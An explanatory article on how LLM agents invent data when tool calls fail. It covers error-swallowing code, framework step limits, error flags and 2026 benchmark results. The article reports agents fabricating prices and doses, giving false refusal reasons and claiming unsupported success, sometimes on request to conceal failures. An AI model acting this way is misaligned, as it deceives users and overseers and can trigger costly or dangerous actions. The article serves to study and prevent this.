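# When a tool call fails and the language model invents the answer: silent fallback and its risk to consequential actions

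## What a silent fallback is

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting, from patterns in its training data, what is likely to come next. Many companies now build applications in which the model also looks up prices, reads customer records and places orders. It does this through tools, which are ordinary software, such as a price service or a database, that the application lets it use. A model that chooses its own steps in this way is usually called an agent.

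A silent fallback occurs when a tool call fails and the language model replaces the missing data with its own guess, without notifying the user or the software that acts on the answer. For example, a server might time out, or a field that should hold a number might be empty. The guess tends to look right because a language model produces plausible text whether or not it has the facts.

### How a tool call works

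The model cannot open a database by itself. It emits a structured request, and the application's code carries it out and returns the result to the conversation. Anthropic's *How tool use works* and OpenAI's *Function calling*, developer documentation for the Claude and GPT models, both describe this process.

Suppose a customer asks a bank's assistant for an account balance. The application sends the model the question and a list of available tools, with each tool's name, description and accepted arguments. The model outputs a tool call naming the balance tool, with the account number as its argument. The application runs the call and receives the payload, meaning everything the tool sends back, including any status field. It passes the payload to the model, which either writes the final answer or makes another tool call.

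*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) represents a tool call using the query *q*, the developer's standing instructions *s* and the call *c*. The tool τ returns a payload *z* = τ(*c*), and the model produces its answer *y* from *q*, *s*, *c* and *z*. Of these four inputs, only *z* carries fresh information from the outside world. If *z* contains nothing usable, the model can still write a fluent answer, but it has to draw the content from the wording of the question and whatever it retained from training.

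A model can do many tasks without calling a tool, such as translating a paragraph or explaining what an invoice is. But a current price can change after training ends, and an account balance is stored in a private system that the training data never covered. Anthropic's guide lists current prices and the contents of a database among the things that need a tool. Without one, the model can produce something that looks like a price, but it has no access to the actual price.

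### The purchase that should not have happened

An invented example shows how this goes wrong. A company tells its purchasing agent to order 400 units of a part if the unit price is below $5. The agent has one tool for prices and one for orders, and it calls the price tool with the right part number. Something has broken inside the price service, which returns this payload:

`{"status":"ok","data":null}`

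The status field indicates success, but the price field is empty. The model states that the unit price is $4.18, concludes that this is under the limit, and calls the order tool, which buys 400 units as requested.

The supplier's true price is $6.90, so the bill is 400 × $6.90 = $2,760, not the 400 × $4.18 = $1,672 that the agent's answer implied. The mistake is larger than the $1,088 difference because the company's rule forbade the purchase at $6.90, so the company should have spent nothing.

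A value is grounded if a reader can trace it to a payload or compute it from one. The $4.18 is not grounded, but a reader can't tell that from the number alone.

### Failures that carry a signal and failures that do not

Sethi and colleagues count a payload as failed when it contains no valid and usable data for the question, regardless of its status field. A payload that gives only the part's colour therefore counts as failed when the query is about price, but not when it is about colour.

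Within these failures they draw the distinction that matters most here. A signalled failure is one whose payload reports that the call did not succeed, as with a timeout or a server error. An unsignalled failure keeps a status of success while the data are missing, corrupted, stale or partial. Their benchmark uses two signalled types and six unsignalled ones, which would look roughly like this if they came from the price tool:

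| Failure | Signalled? | A payload the price tool might return |
|---|---|---|
| Server error | Yes | `{"status":"error","code":500}` |
| Timeout | Yes | `{"status":"error","message":"timed out"}` |
| Empty result | No | `{"status":"ok","data":null}` |
| Corrupted value | No | `{"status":"ok","data":{"price":"#Zx!!"}}` |
| Redacted value | No | `{"status":"ok","data":{"price":"[REDACTED]"}}` |
| Missing field | No | `{"status":"ok","data":{"colour":"grey"}}` |
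| Stale value | No | `{"status":"ok","data":{"price":4.55,"as_of":"2023-02-11"}}` |
| Truncated response | No | `{"status":"ok","data":{"pri` |

Unsignalled failures also turn up outside the laboratory. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, sent altered requests to live commercial services. One people-search service returned 28,417 records when the request used the service's own abbreviation, "vp", and zero records when it used "vice_president". Both responses came with HTTP status 200, the web's code for success, and neither had an error field. A caller who sees the zero cannot tell whether no such people exist or whether the service failed to understand the word. (Several of the study's authors work for Monid, the company whose platform carried the requests. They did release an identifier for every call, so outsiders can check the measurements.)

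The same thing happens in servers that follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. *A Taxonomy of Runtime Faults in Model Context Protocol Servers* (2026) includes cases where a server returns a success response even though the underlying tool has failed.

A failure is a borderline case when only part of the result signals it. Mehan (2026), in *Can MCP Clients Decide What to Do After Failure?*, safely provoked 21 failures on ten MCP servers. In 3 of them, the text of the result described a failure but the machine-readable fields did not mark one. A model that reads the text can notice such a failure, but software that checks only the fields will treat it as a success. The sample is small and gives little indication of how common this pattern is.

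### Four ways to answer

Once the payload has failed, Sethi and colleagues sort the model's answer by what it presents as fact. If it gives a value, they ask whether it also warns that the value may be unreliable. If it gives none, they ask whether its stated reason matches what actually happened. That leaves four types of answer, here applied to the empty price payload:

| Answer type | Sample sentence |
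|---|---|
| Honest failure report | "The price service returned no price for this part, so I have not placed the order." |
| Unfaithful refusal | "Company policy does not allow me to view supplier prices." |
| Hedged value | "The unit price is probably about $4.18, but I could not confirm it." |
| Fabrication | "The unit price is $4.18, which is below your $5 limit." |

A model also fabricates when it passes unusable content along as the answer, which counts as a relay. For example, it might report "The current price is #Zx!!" or read a missing value as zero. In the purchasing example, a relayed zero would do just as much damage as an invented price, since $0 is also below $5.

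An unfaithful refusal triggers no purchase, but it still misleads the operator. *Guardrails as Scapegoats* (Singh, 2026) describes an assistant that refused to give a patient's allergy history, citing privacy and security protocols. Neither its instructions nor the tool's description contained any such rule, and the tool had in fact returned nothing usable. An operator who reads that refusal will think the assistant is cautiously following policy, and so won't fix the broken connection. A refusal is unfaithful only if the reason it gives is false. If the price tool really did not cover that supplier, an agent that gave this as its reason for declining would be reporting honestly.

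A model that gives a value after a failed call hardly ever adds a caveat, at least in the experiments of Sethi and colleagues, who found one hedged value among 5,111 responses.

Other researchers draw the boundaries differently. Singh counts it as fabrication when a model answers an empty payload with "no transactions found", as if the tool had verified that. In our example, the model would tell the buyer that the supplier lists no price for the part. That is an error if the lookup broke, but the buyer gets no invented figure. Singh's rates therefore cover more than invented values.

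### Errors that resemble it

A malformed call goes wrong before the tool has done any work, for example because the model leaves out the part number or writes it in a format the tool rejects. Usually the tool returns an error and the model tries again. According to Anthropic's *Handle tool calls*, Claude will retry an invalid request two or three times with corrections before it apologises to the user. If the tool returns no error, a malformed call can still lead to an unsignalled failure. When Li and colleagues wrote a company-size range as "51-200" where the people-search service expected "51,200", the service dropped the filter without reporting an error and returned 160,884 records, exactly as many as with no size filter. In such a case the malformed call causes the failure, but whether a silent fallback follows depends on what the model does with the payload.

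A tool can also work as designed and return a wrong figure. If someone at the supplier mistypes the price list and the tool returns 4.18, a model that repeats $4.18 has reported its source correctly. The value is false but grounded in the tool's output, so the fix is to correct the price list.

Partial data make this distinction harder to draw. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, describe an agent that received only half the rows of a table and reported total revenue "across all rows" of 32,000, when the correct total was 48,750. Every number it added came from the tool, but the data it received did not support its claim to have added all the rows. They call the mechanism silent ingestion, meaning that the agent accepts faulty data as valid when it first receives them and bases its answer on them. Their study counts any wrong or unsupported value that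 an agent asserts as a fabrication, even if the model did not make the number up.

Attacks can also produce bad values. Someone can plant a false price on a web page that the tool will read, or hide an instruction to the model there. The bad value then comes from the payload, whereas in a silent fallback the model makes up a value to fill a gap in the data, which can happen without an adversary.

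The log of the exchange usually shows which error occurred. If 4.18 appears in the payload, the error came from the tool or from whoever supplied its data. If the payload is null, the number came from the model.

### Why a loud failure is repairable

Kaynar and colleagues observe that later steps can recover from a reported failure but not from a silent fabrication. This is because a program can test for an error marker and then retry, switch to another price source, or hold the order and alert a person.

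The model can often fix a failed call itself. Model Context Protocol's *Errors*, a page of the standard's developer documentation, gives the example of a model that asks for a note called "drafts" and gets an error listing the only note available, "welcome". The model then retries with the correct name. The content of the error message matters a good deal. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) reports that agents which had hit a rate limit, a cap on how often they may call a service, recovered in 6% of cases when the message contained only an instruction to wait and in 88% when it named the call to repeat.

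A loud failure can still cause harm, and it makes repair possible only if a person or program acts on the error. Mehan points out that repeating an operation that has already partly gone through can do real damage, such as placing an order twice. A visible error also doesn't guarantee an honest answer. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Transparent Agents*, showed models the failed result and still got claims of success, mostly when the user demanded a definite choice or asked the model to conceal the failure.

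Nothing about the invented $4.18 price shows that the tool call failed. The retry code never runs because it received no error. The price passes a check that it is a positive number below $5, and the buyer sees an ordinary price for an ordinary part. The only trace of the failure is the null payload in the log, and nobody has a reason to open the log until the invoice arrives at $6.90 a unit. By then, the parts may have shipped.

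### When falling back is reasonable

A model should still try to help when a tool fails. If a user asks for the capital of Australia and the encyclopedia search times out, the model should say that the search failed and that, from general knowledge, the capital is Canberra. The user then has the answer and knows where it came from. Even when the model cannot get the missing information, it can usually help in some other way. In the scheme of Zhu and colleagues, a model that cannot open an attachment may ask the user to upload it again or give advice that does not depend on the contents, but it may not summarise the file.

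Such a fallback is acceptable because the model discloses it and little depends on the result. Disclosure alone does not turn a guess into evidence, so Zhu and colleagues treat even a hedged numerical guess as requiring information the model never received. The purchasing agent could fairly have written that the price service returned nothing, that similar parts used to cost around $4, and that it had not placed the order. A manager sketching next year's budget might find that useful, but it would not justify buying 400 units.

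## How application code lets the fallback happen

The model writes the invented price, but ordinary software usually contributes by discarding the error when a service fails, or by prompting the model for an answer it has no data to give. Programmers have sensible reasons for writing such code, and much of it did little harm when only people and conventional programs read its output.

### An error replaced by an empty result

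In most programming languages a failed operation raises an exception, an error that halts the program unless some code catches it. The quickest way to keep a program running is to catch every exception and return something empty:

```
function get_price(part):
    try:
        return price_service.lookup(part)
    catch any error:
        return {"status": "ok", "data": null}
```

If the price service times out, it signals the failure. The last two lines of this function discard that signal and return the same payload that led the purchasing agent to invent the $4.18 price.

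Programmers call this swallowing an exception, and on a shopping page it can be the right choice. If the service that recommends related products breaks, returning an empty list lets the rest of the page load, and the customer sees a blank space. But a language model that receives the same empty list has to write something about it.

Catching "any error" also hides mistakes in the program itself. If a programmer renames `lookup` and forgets to update this function, every call fails and returns null. The price tool then appears to be working but to have no prices.

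An empty result may be genuine or may hide a failure, as with the people search that returned zero records. One payload in the benchmark by Sethi and colleagues contains the message "Query executed, no rows returned". If an agent that ships goods on credit requests a customer's unpaid invoices and gets this message, the customer may owe nothing, or the query may have timed out and the code returned an empty result instead of an error.

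### A command that falls through to chat

Some applications pick the tool before the model is involved. A router compares the user's message with a list of commands and passes anything it does not recognise to the model as conversation:

```
if message matches a built-in command:
    run that command
else if message matches a module's command:
    run that command
else:
    return model.chat(message)
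```

obi-jam, in *Your Agent Is Hallucinating Answers Instead of Running Tools*, describes a bot on the chat service Discord with a `/status` command that should have read live system figures from a file. The developer had registered the command as `status`, without the slash, so it never matched. The code behind it was also in a form the router could not run. Every `/status` request therefore went to the model as chat. The replies contained invented metrics, dollar amounts and usernames in the format of a real status report, and they described subcommands that nobody had built.

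Strictly speaking, no tool call failed, because none took place. The log therefore contains no null payload, and any retry code inside the tool had nothing to retry. This is one developer's account of one bot, so it illustrates the mechanism but doesn't show how common it is.

obi-jam recommends returning "Unknown command" when a message is clearly a command and matches nothing. The slash makes that easy. A router that sorts ordinary sentences has no such marker to go by. If "How much have I got left?" fails to match the balance tool, it looks like any other chat message.

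### A loop that accepts an answer without a tool call

An agent runs inside a loop in the application's code:

```
repeat up to 15 times:
    reply = model(question, tools, results_so_far)
    if reply is a final answer:
        return reply
    results_so_far.add(run(reply.tool_call))
```

This loop accepts a final answer on any pass, including the first, when `results_so_far` is still empty. The older AgentExecutor class in LangChain, a framework for building agents, uses a similar loop with a default limit of 15 passes. Accepting an answer without a tool call is useful when a user types "thanks", which needs no database query, but the loop also accepts one when the user asks for an account balance.

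Remediate Labs' *My Agent Ran for 58 Seconds and Made Up Every Number* describes an agent that a developer built to diagnose failed automated software tests on the code-hosting site GitHub. The agent had tools to list the test runs and fetch their logs. It produced a report with run numbers, branch names, timestamps and a root cause, but the trace, a record of each step the agent took, showed a single 58-second step and no tool calls.

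The developer blamed a line in the loop's instructions that let the model answer once it had "enough information", and suspected that the model knew the popular repository from its training data. After the developer rewrote the request to make the tool calls mandatory, the trace showed three calls. The developer's explanation is plausible but was not tested separately, and a before-and-after comparison of traces is weak evidence that firmer wording will keep working.

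Application code can enforce a rule that the model might ignore if it appeared only in the prompt. Sethi and colleagues forced a tool call on the first turn of each live test, and a purchasing application could likewise force a price lookup. Forcing a call would have prevented the invented test report but not the $4.18 price, because that agent did call its price tool.

### A step limit that demands an answer

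An agent loop needs a step limit because an agent with a broken tool might otherwise retry forever, and every step costs money. Suppose the price service is down and correctly returns a timeout error each time. The purchasing agent retries until it reaches the limit, and what happens next depends on the framework.

According to LangChain's reference page *early_stopping_method*, the older class defaults to "force", which returns a fixed sentence stating that the agent hit its limit. The alternative, "generate", calls the model one last time for an answer based on the steps so far. To prompt that answer, the code adds the words "I now need to return a final answer".

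LangChain's old documentation page *Max Iterations* compares the "force" and "generate" settings in a run designed to get stuck. The model asks twice for a tool called Jester, and both times it is told that no such tool is valid. With "force", the run ends with a notice that the agent stopped. With "generate", it ends with "Jester is the tool to use for this question", which has the form of an answer even though both calls failed. In the later source code, only an agent class that LangChain has marked for removal still supports "generate", and the other types raise an error if a developer selects it.

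The "force" setting is safer, although it returns its notice in the same output field as a real answer. A person will understand the notice, but a program that passes the output to another agent passes only text, with no error flag.

CrewAI, another agent framework, requests an answer when an agent reaches its iteration limit. Its documentation describes the limit as the number of iterations "before the agent must provide its best answer". One page gives the default as 20 and another as 25, so a developer should check the installed version. In *How to deal with failing tasks?*, a thread on CrewAI's forum, a user complains that the framework marked a task as done even though its tool had failed. According to the reply, the code requests a final answer when the agent reaches its limit, which this user had set to one.

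The smolagents framework, from the AI company Hugging Face, does much the same. Hugging Face's *Agents* lists a default limit of 20 steps. When an agent reaches the limit, smolagents sends the model a record of the attempt, with a note that the agent got stuck and a request to answer the original task. The model cannot call tools when it writes this answer. The framework records a step-limit error in the agent's memory, but by default the calling program receives only the answer.

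The forced answer also bypasses smolagents' optional checks, which are functions that inspect a final answer before the framework accepts it. If a check rejects an ungrounded price on all 20 steps, the framework prompts the model for one more answer and returns it unchecked.

A model that is forced to answer can still report the timeouts instead of inventing a result. Sethi and colleagues tested a similar situation by prohibiting tool calls after the third turn of their live tests, and the model still almost never fabricated when the payloads made the failure clear. But they ran the frameworks' general prompts in their own test loops, so the result does not cover CrewAI's instruction to give a "best answer" or smolagents' closing request.

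Other products stop with an error when an agent runs out of iterations. *How to Resolve the “Maximum iterations of ‘25’ reached” Agent Runtime Error*, a post by PD on the forum of the automation company UiPath, gives the error code and advises raising the limit from 25 to 100. That helps with a long task, but if the tool is down, it mostly leads to more failed calls. *Max Iterations Exceeded*, in the documentation of the data company Narrative, also describes a run that ends with a named error, which a calling program can test for.

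Application code can also let the model write the last message without encouraging it to guess. *CRITICAL*, a step-limit prompt on the code-hosting site GitCode, requires the model to state that it has reached the limit and list everything it has not completed. An agent that followed this prompt would list the price lookup as unfinished.

### A setting that permits general knowledge

Many assistants answer questions by searching a company's documents. When the search finds nothing, the assistant can either report that or let the model answer from its training. Microsoft's Copilot Studio, a product for building such assistants, has offered a setting that lets the assistant draw on the model's general knowledge. Whoever configures the assistant then makes the choice, and may never see the code.

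A single switch applies to both harmless questions, such as how to merge two cells in a spreadsheet, and risky ones, such as how many days a customer has to return a coat.

Some customers ask for this kind of fallback. Nairac requested it in *enable fallback answers when documentation is incomplete*, a post on the forum of Guru, which sells a workplace knowledge base. Nairac wanted the agent to label material as "document-based" or "inferred", and wanted each company to choose the phrase that introduces an inferred answer. With those labels, the fallback would no longer be silent. Someone replied that, in the meantime, Nairac could try a prompt telling the model to "make a best guess" where the documents lack detail.

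### How an error reaches the model

An application that catches an error and keeps it still has to pass it to the model. The Model Context Protocol, Anthropic's API (the interface through which programs use Claude) and OpenAI's function calling each handle this differently:

| Interface | Where the tool's output goes | How the developer marks a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Model Context Protocol | `content`, inside the result | `isError: true` beside the content |
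| Anthropic's API | a `tool_result` block | `is_error: true` in the block |
| OpenAI's function calling | the `output` of a `function_call_output` item | in the output itself, as text or an error code |

The Model Context Protocol distinguishes two kinds of error. If the request is wrong, such as when it names a tool that does not exist, the server can send a protocol error instead of a result. If the tool runs and fails, the server should send a normal result with `isError` set to true, so the model can read what went wrong and try something else.

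Both error flags are optional. If a programmer leaves out `isError`, the server reports a failed call as a success by default. OpenAI's format has no separate flag, so the model relies on what the developer writes in the output to recognize a failure. "Price service timed out" makes the failure clear, whereas the model has to guess what an empty string means.

Application code can also lose an error when it passes a tool result from one system to another. Suppose a Model Context Protocol server returns the content "Part 7731: no response" with `isError` set to true, and an application passes the result to an OpenAI model. If the application copies only the content, the flag is lost, and the model has to work out whether the supplier, the database or the part is at fault. The developer needs to state in the text that the call failed.

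Even a complete set of fields can mislead, because a tool's response passes through several layers of software and each layer reports only on its own work. Here is what a price server might return over the web:

```
HTTP/1.1 200 OK

{"jsonrpc": "2.0", "id": 7,
 "result": {
   "isError": false,
   "content": [{"type": "text",
                "text": "Lookup failed: database unavailable"}]}}
```

The 200 on the first line correctly shows that the web server received the request and responded, and the `result` field correctly shows that the server understood the message. `isError` should be true but is not, perhaps because the tool's author caught a database exception and returned its message as ordinary text. The problem appears only in the last line. Mehan found the same pattern in tests.

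Correcting the flag would not change the first line, because the Model Context Protocol delivers a tool's failure inside a normal result and the HTTP status can still be 200. A monitoring system that counts only HTTP errors would show the price service as healthy even if every lookup failed.

### What nine frameworks leave unsaid

Even when an error reaches the model intact, the model may have no instructions for handling it. A natural place for them would be the system prompt, the standing instructions that an agent framework gives the model before the user's question. In 2026, Sethi and colleagues audited the system prompts of nine production frameworks, recording the exact version of each, and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool returned an error or an unusable result.

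Their paper names only the three frameworks whose prompts it tests: CrewAI, LlamaIndex and smolagents. The researchers promise to release the full list in a code repository, so readers cannot check the other six from the paper alone. All three tested prompts led to fabrications, most often CrewAI's, which the researchers say most firmly requires a final answer.

The audit covers what the frameworks ship, and a company can add its own instructions. A framework whose prompt doesn't mention failure may still address it elsewhere. For example, smolagents has a separate template for agents that work under another agent, with an instruction to return as much context as possible if the task does not succeed. This is helpful, but it applies to the task as a whole, so it doesn't cover an agent that receives a null price, fills in $4.18 and reports that the task succeeded.

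Sethi and colleagues argue that the missing instruction, which would tell the model what to do when a tool returns nothing, matters more than the common instruction to base answers on the tool's output. A model told only to answer from that output has no approved course of action when it is empty. They compared different added instructions on the same test items, and their evidence is strongest for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model they tested most fully.

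### Why engineers add fallbacks, and when they distrust them

Engineers have good reason to want an application to carry on after a failure. If an agent needs ten tool calls to finish a task and each call works 99% of the time, independently of the others, all ten will succeed in about 90% of tasks (0.99¹⁰). Without retries or alternatives, the rest would end in an error message.

*AGENTOPS04-BP03 Develop fallback behavior and error handling for tool invocations*, guidance from Amazon's cloud-computing business, AWS, lists having no fallback path as a mistake. It recommends a chain that runs from the main tool to a secondary one, then to a reduced mode of operation, and finally to a person, with no step where the model guesses. For the purchasing agent, the chain might try a second price feed, then prepare the order without sending it, then alert a buyer.

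AWS also recommends an automatic cutoff, which blocks a tool that keeps failing and tries it again after a pause. Its example thresholds are errors in half of all calls within 60 seconds, or five timeouts in a row. This helps when a failing service returns errors or times out. It would not block a price tool that returned `{"status":"ok","data":null}` all afternoon, because it would count every call as a success. A cutoff placed outside the `get_price` function above would also miss the timeouts inside that function, because they would never reach it.

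Engineers who build distributed systems have long objected to fallbacks that are rarely used. The backup code runs only when something else has broken, so its bugs appear when the system is already in trouble. For example, a backup price feed might list prices per box of ten while the main feed lists them per part, and nobody would notice until the main feed failed. A backup may also collapse when every agent switches to it at once, and one that works smoothly can hide the original fault for weeks. The usual remedies are to make the main path more reliable or to send some everyday traffic through the backup so that it stays tested.

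A model's guess is about the worst fallback available, because nobody designed it and no test that uses a working price service will trigger it. Testers can find it by deliberately breaking the price service in a trial environment and checking whether the agent still places the order. Switching the service off covers only failures that produce an error, so testers also have to make the service return a success status with no price.

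## How often models state values their tools did not return

In 2026, four research groups deliberately broke tools and recorded what the model then told the user. The main rates they reported range from 14% to 57%.

| Study | Models behind the rate | Responses | What the rate counts | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sethi and colleagues | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 688 | Fabrications and unfaithful refusals | 14.10% |
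| Kaynar and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, DeepSeek-V4, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2,100 | Wrong or unsupported values stated as fact | 17.3% |
| Zhu and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and four others | 1,200 | Claims of success that the evidence does not support | 22.8% |
| Singh | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B | 396 | Invented values, and "no records found" given as a result | 56.6% |

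Each rate covers only runs with a deliberately broken tool. How often an agent invents a value in daily use also depends on how often its tools fail, which none of the four groups measured. Suppose an agent looks up 1,000 prices a day, 1% of the lookups return nothing, and the model invents a price in 8% of those cases. The agent will then use, on average, 0.8 invented prices a day, or between five and six a week.

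Research on the problem goes back at least to 2024, when Sun and colleagues published *Tools Fail*, on detecting silent errors in faulty tools.

### What a signal changes

In the simplest of the four tests, the model can only report the failure or hide it. Sethi and colleagues wrote 1,024 questions about 16 fictional internal systems, including a bank, a warehouse and a medical records service. The answer to each question is one exact value, such as the balance of a named account. The model cannot know these values from training because every account and patient is fictional. It must call its only tool, which returns one of the eight failed payloads described earlier, from a server error to a truncated response. If the model retries, it gets the same payload.

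The researchers left 336 questions out of the main analysis because the tool's description did not cover the value requested. Refusing for this reason was honest, but the model that judged the answers had labelled some of these refusals unfaithful. A human annotator checked ten of those labels and disagreed with all ten. The exclusion left 688 questions, 86 for each type of failure.

The main result comes from a short system prompt of the kind a company might write, which told the model to base its answer on the value the tool returned. Under that prompt the dishonest rate was:

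(fabrications + unfaithful refusals) ÷ responses = (96 + 1) ÷ 688 = 14.10%

The 95% confidence interval is 8.05% to 20.75%. It is wide because questions about the same system share a template and a tool, so the 688 answers provide less information than 688 unrelated ones would.

The average combines types of failure with very different dishonest rates. The table gives these rates under the company-style prompt, a neutral prompt that does not mention tool output, and the prompt that ships with the smolagents framework.

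| Failure | Neutral prompt | Company-style prompt | smolagents prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% | 31.4% |
| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% | 24.4% |
| Stale value | 7.0% | 18.6% | 19.8% |
| Missing field | 11.6% | 14.0% | 4.7% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| Truncated response | 8.1% | 3.5% | 10.5% |
| Server error (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 1.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

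Under the company-style prompt, none of the 172 responses to signalled failures were dishonest, compared with 97 of 516 (18.8%) for unsignalled failures. The overall rate of 14.10% therefore depends on the test using all eight types of failure equally often, and a real service will have its own mix of failures. For example, the rate was 0% for timeouts and 8.1% for empty results. If a price tool times out in nine failures out of ten and returns an empty result in the tenth, the expected rate is 0.9 × 0% + 0.1 × 8.1%, or about 0.8% of failures.

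Redacted and corrupted payloads have the highest rates, but they put something in the field where the value should be, and a model can simply repeat it. "The balance is [REDACTED]" counts the same as "The balance is $4,182.30", although any customer would notice that the first is wrong. The published rates combine the two kinds of answer, so the 45.3% may include many that would fool nobody. An empty result contains no such text to repeat, so the 8.1% is a better guide to the null price in the purchasing example.

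Framework prompts did not remove the problem. The overall dishonest rate was 12.06% with smolagents' prompt, 13.41% with LlamaIndex's and 24.67% with CrewAI's, against 10.17% with the neutral prompt. CrewAI's rate was nearly twice LlamaIndex's. The researchers measured both by replaying a finished tool call and asking for a single reply, but they ran smolagents' prompt in a live loop on the 688 questions, so its rate is not directly comparable with the other two.

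Three other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, answered the same questions under a few of the prompts. All three fabricated 6 to 17 percentage points more often under the company-style prompt than under the neutral one, and the smaller models had higher fabrication rates.

*AgentCheck* (2026) tested five agents and found a similar pattern. Every agent did worst when the tool returned stale, contradictory, irrelevant or empty data with no error code. DeepSeek, the best of the five, scored 29 out of 40 on those faults and 76 out of 80 on the rest. When the tool returned the 2011 census figure for a question about India's current population, three of the five agents presented it as current.

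### Tasks with several steps

Most agents do more than fetch one number, and longer tasks give them more ways to recover or go wrong. Kaynar and colleagues built a test environment called RetryRealistic, with real files and file permissions, working databases, a local web server and a command line. They wrote 30 tasks that need between two and seven tool calls. In each task, they made a chosen call fail but left another route to the correct answer.

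The researchers ran each model three times on every combination of task and applicable fault. They compared each final answer with the known correct one and marked it correct, fabricated or an honest failure. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 5.5% of runs, Llama 3.1 70B in 18.7%, Claude Haiku 4.5 in 19.0% and Llama 3.1 8B in 25.9%. Haiku found the correct answer almost as often as DeepSeek (62.9% of runs against 67.6%), so a model that often recovers from faults may still fabricate when it does not recover.

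| Fault | Fabricated | Honest failure | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 38.3% | 22.2% | 39.5% |
| Malformed output | 16.4% | 28.1% | 55.6% |
| Permission denied | 15.3% | 78.1% | 6.6% |
| Timeout | 14.7% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Network error | 13.9% | 27.8% | 58.3% |
| Login required | 13.2% | 53.4% | 33.3% |
| Program exits with an error | 11.1% | 33.3% | 55.6% |
| File or record not found | 11.1% | 30.3% | 58.6% |
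| Database locked | 6.1% | 38.6% | 55.3% |

Partial data caused the most damage, through the silent ingestion described earlier. Faults with an explicit error still led to fabrication in 6% to 15% of runs, which is surprising because Sethi and colleagues had found almost none. The wrong values may have come from later steps, since an agent in RetryRealistic keeps working after the error. Half of all retries after a timeout succeed, and an agent that gives up on one source can turn to another, misread it and report a wrong total.

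In one experiment, the researchers kept the broken call the same on 27 of the tasks and changed only what it returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after misleading partial data, 19.8% after a valid but empty result, and 16.0% after a message that the data were unavailable. The explicit message therefore led to only slightly less fabrication than an empty result, but both led to much less than partial data. The benefit of the message over partial data varied by model. DeepSeek's rate fell from 25% with partial data to zero with the message, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell only from 37% to 33%.

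Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault affects fabrication more than the choice of model does. Their analysis supports this only modestly, since the type of fault accounts for about 6% of the variation in whether a run ends in fabrication and the choice of model for about 4%. Most of the variation is due to other factors, perhaps the task or chance.

### When a visible failure is not enough

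A model can also report success despite a clear record of failure because the user wants an answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this with 100 written scenarios. In each, the model receives a user's request and the record of a tool failure, such as a browser timeout, a missing attachment or a crashed test program, and writes one reply. Six models answered every scenario twice under a baseline instruction to be accurate and helpful, which gave 1,200 replies. The study's other 2,400 replies tested instructions meant to reduce the errors.

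Of the baseline replies, 22.8% claimed a success that the model had no evidence for, and 28.3% contained a concrete detail, such as a count or a quotation, that the model could not have known. Human scorers judged three-quarters of the baseline replies useful.

The scenarios came in five versions. One was neutral, and in the others the user stated the expected answer, claimed to be in a hurry, demanded a choice between options, or asked the model to conceal the failure. For the first three models in the study (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 3), the demand for a choice produced false success in 85.0% of replies. The neutral, hurried and expected-answer versions produced almost none.

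The paper gives no exact rate for concealment, but its other figures imply an upper limit. The overall rate for these three models was 28.5%, and each version supplied a fifth of the replies, so forced choice contributed 17 percentage points of the total. Nearly all of the remaining 11.5 points must come from requests to conceal, so the rate for those requests was at most 57.5%.

The 22.8% depends heavily on how many demanding users the test included. With neutral requests alone, the first three models would have scored close to zero, in line with Sethi and colleagues' results for signalled failures. However, each version of the test used different tasks, so some of the gap between versions may come from the tasks instead of the pressure.

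When a user insists on "yes" or "no" and the model complies, the user gets a verdict on a document that nobody opened. The demand arguably rules out the honest reply, which may excuse the model a little. Software can impose the same constraint by accident. If the purchasing agent has to fill in a form whose price field accepts only a number, it has nowhere to record that the price service returned nothing. Zhu and colleagues tested demands in the user's message, not forms of this kind.

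Models can invent values even without pressure from the user. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) includes logs from agents whose files or tools had failed. In one, the agent searched for a dose of Xarelto, a blood thinner, recorded "Dose found: None", and then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. These logs are selected illustrations, so they show that the behaviour occurs but not how often.

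Models also override a clear message that a tool found nothing reliable when they are already confident of an answer. Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, gave seven agents a search tool over 21 million Wikipedia passages and removed the passages that answered each question. The tool returned a message that it had found no reliable results and that the index might lack the information, whereas an ordinary search tool would have returned irrelevant passages.

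Two Qwen3 models declined to answer 97% of the time, up from 23% with the ordinary tool. Claude Haiku 4.5's rate rose from 28% to 57%. The average rate for the larger Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely changed, from 1.4% to 3.2%. Opus 5.5 answered about 45% of the questions correctly from memory and gave answers scored as wrong or hedged on about 47%. Search-R1, a small model trained to search, almost never declined. In 72% of its wrong answers after a refusal, its written reasoning included a finding that the tool had never returned.

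These questions are about public facts, like the capital of Australia, for which memory can be a fair substitute. The scoring does not separate answers that mentioned the failed search from those that did not, so the results do not give a rate of silent fallback. They also do not show that Opus 5.5 would invent the balance of a fictional account. Harder cases, such as the list price of a well-known product, fall between these two. That price may well appear in a model's training data, and the model could give last year's price from memory when a lookup fails, as these models answered from memory when a search failed.

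### Whether "no records found" is a fabrication

The highest of the four rates has a different explanation. Singh wrote 30 routine office requests, such as for an employee's record or a customer's orders, and gave four models a set of 12 tools. Singh tested each request on every model with each of four unsignalled failures: an empty list, a null value, an unfamiliar error code in place of the data, and a record containing only an identifier. Of the 480 runs, 396 ended in a usable answer.

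The fabrication rate was 55.0% for GPT-4o, 53.8% for GPT-4o mini, 50.0% for Llama 3.3 70B and 74.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. But one reply that Singh gives as a typical fabrication is "It seems that there is no profile data available for user ID usr_4821". A typical honest reply says that the model couldn't retrieve the profile and that the data may not be available. Singh's definition counts only the first as a fabrication, though many users would take the two to mean the same thing.

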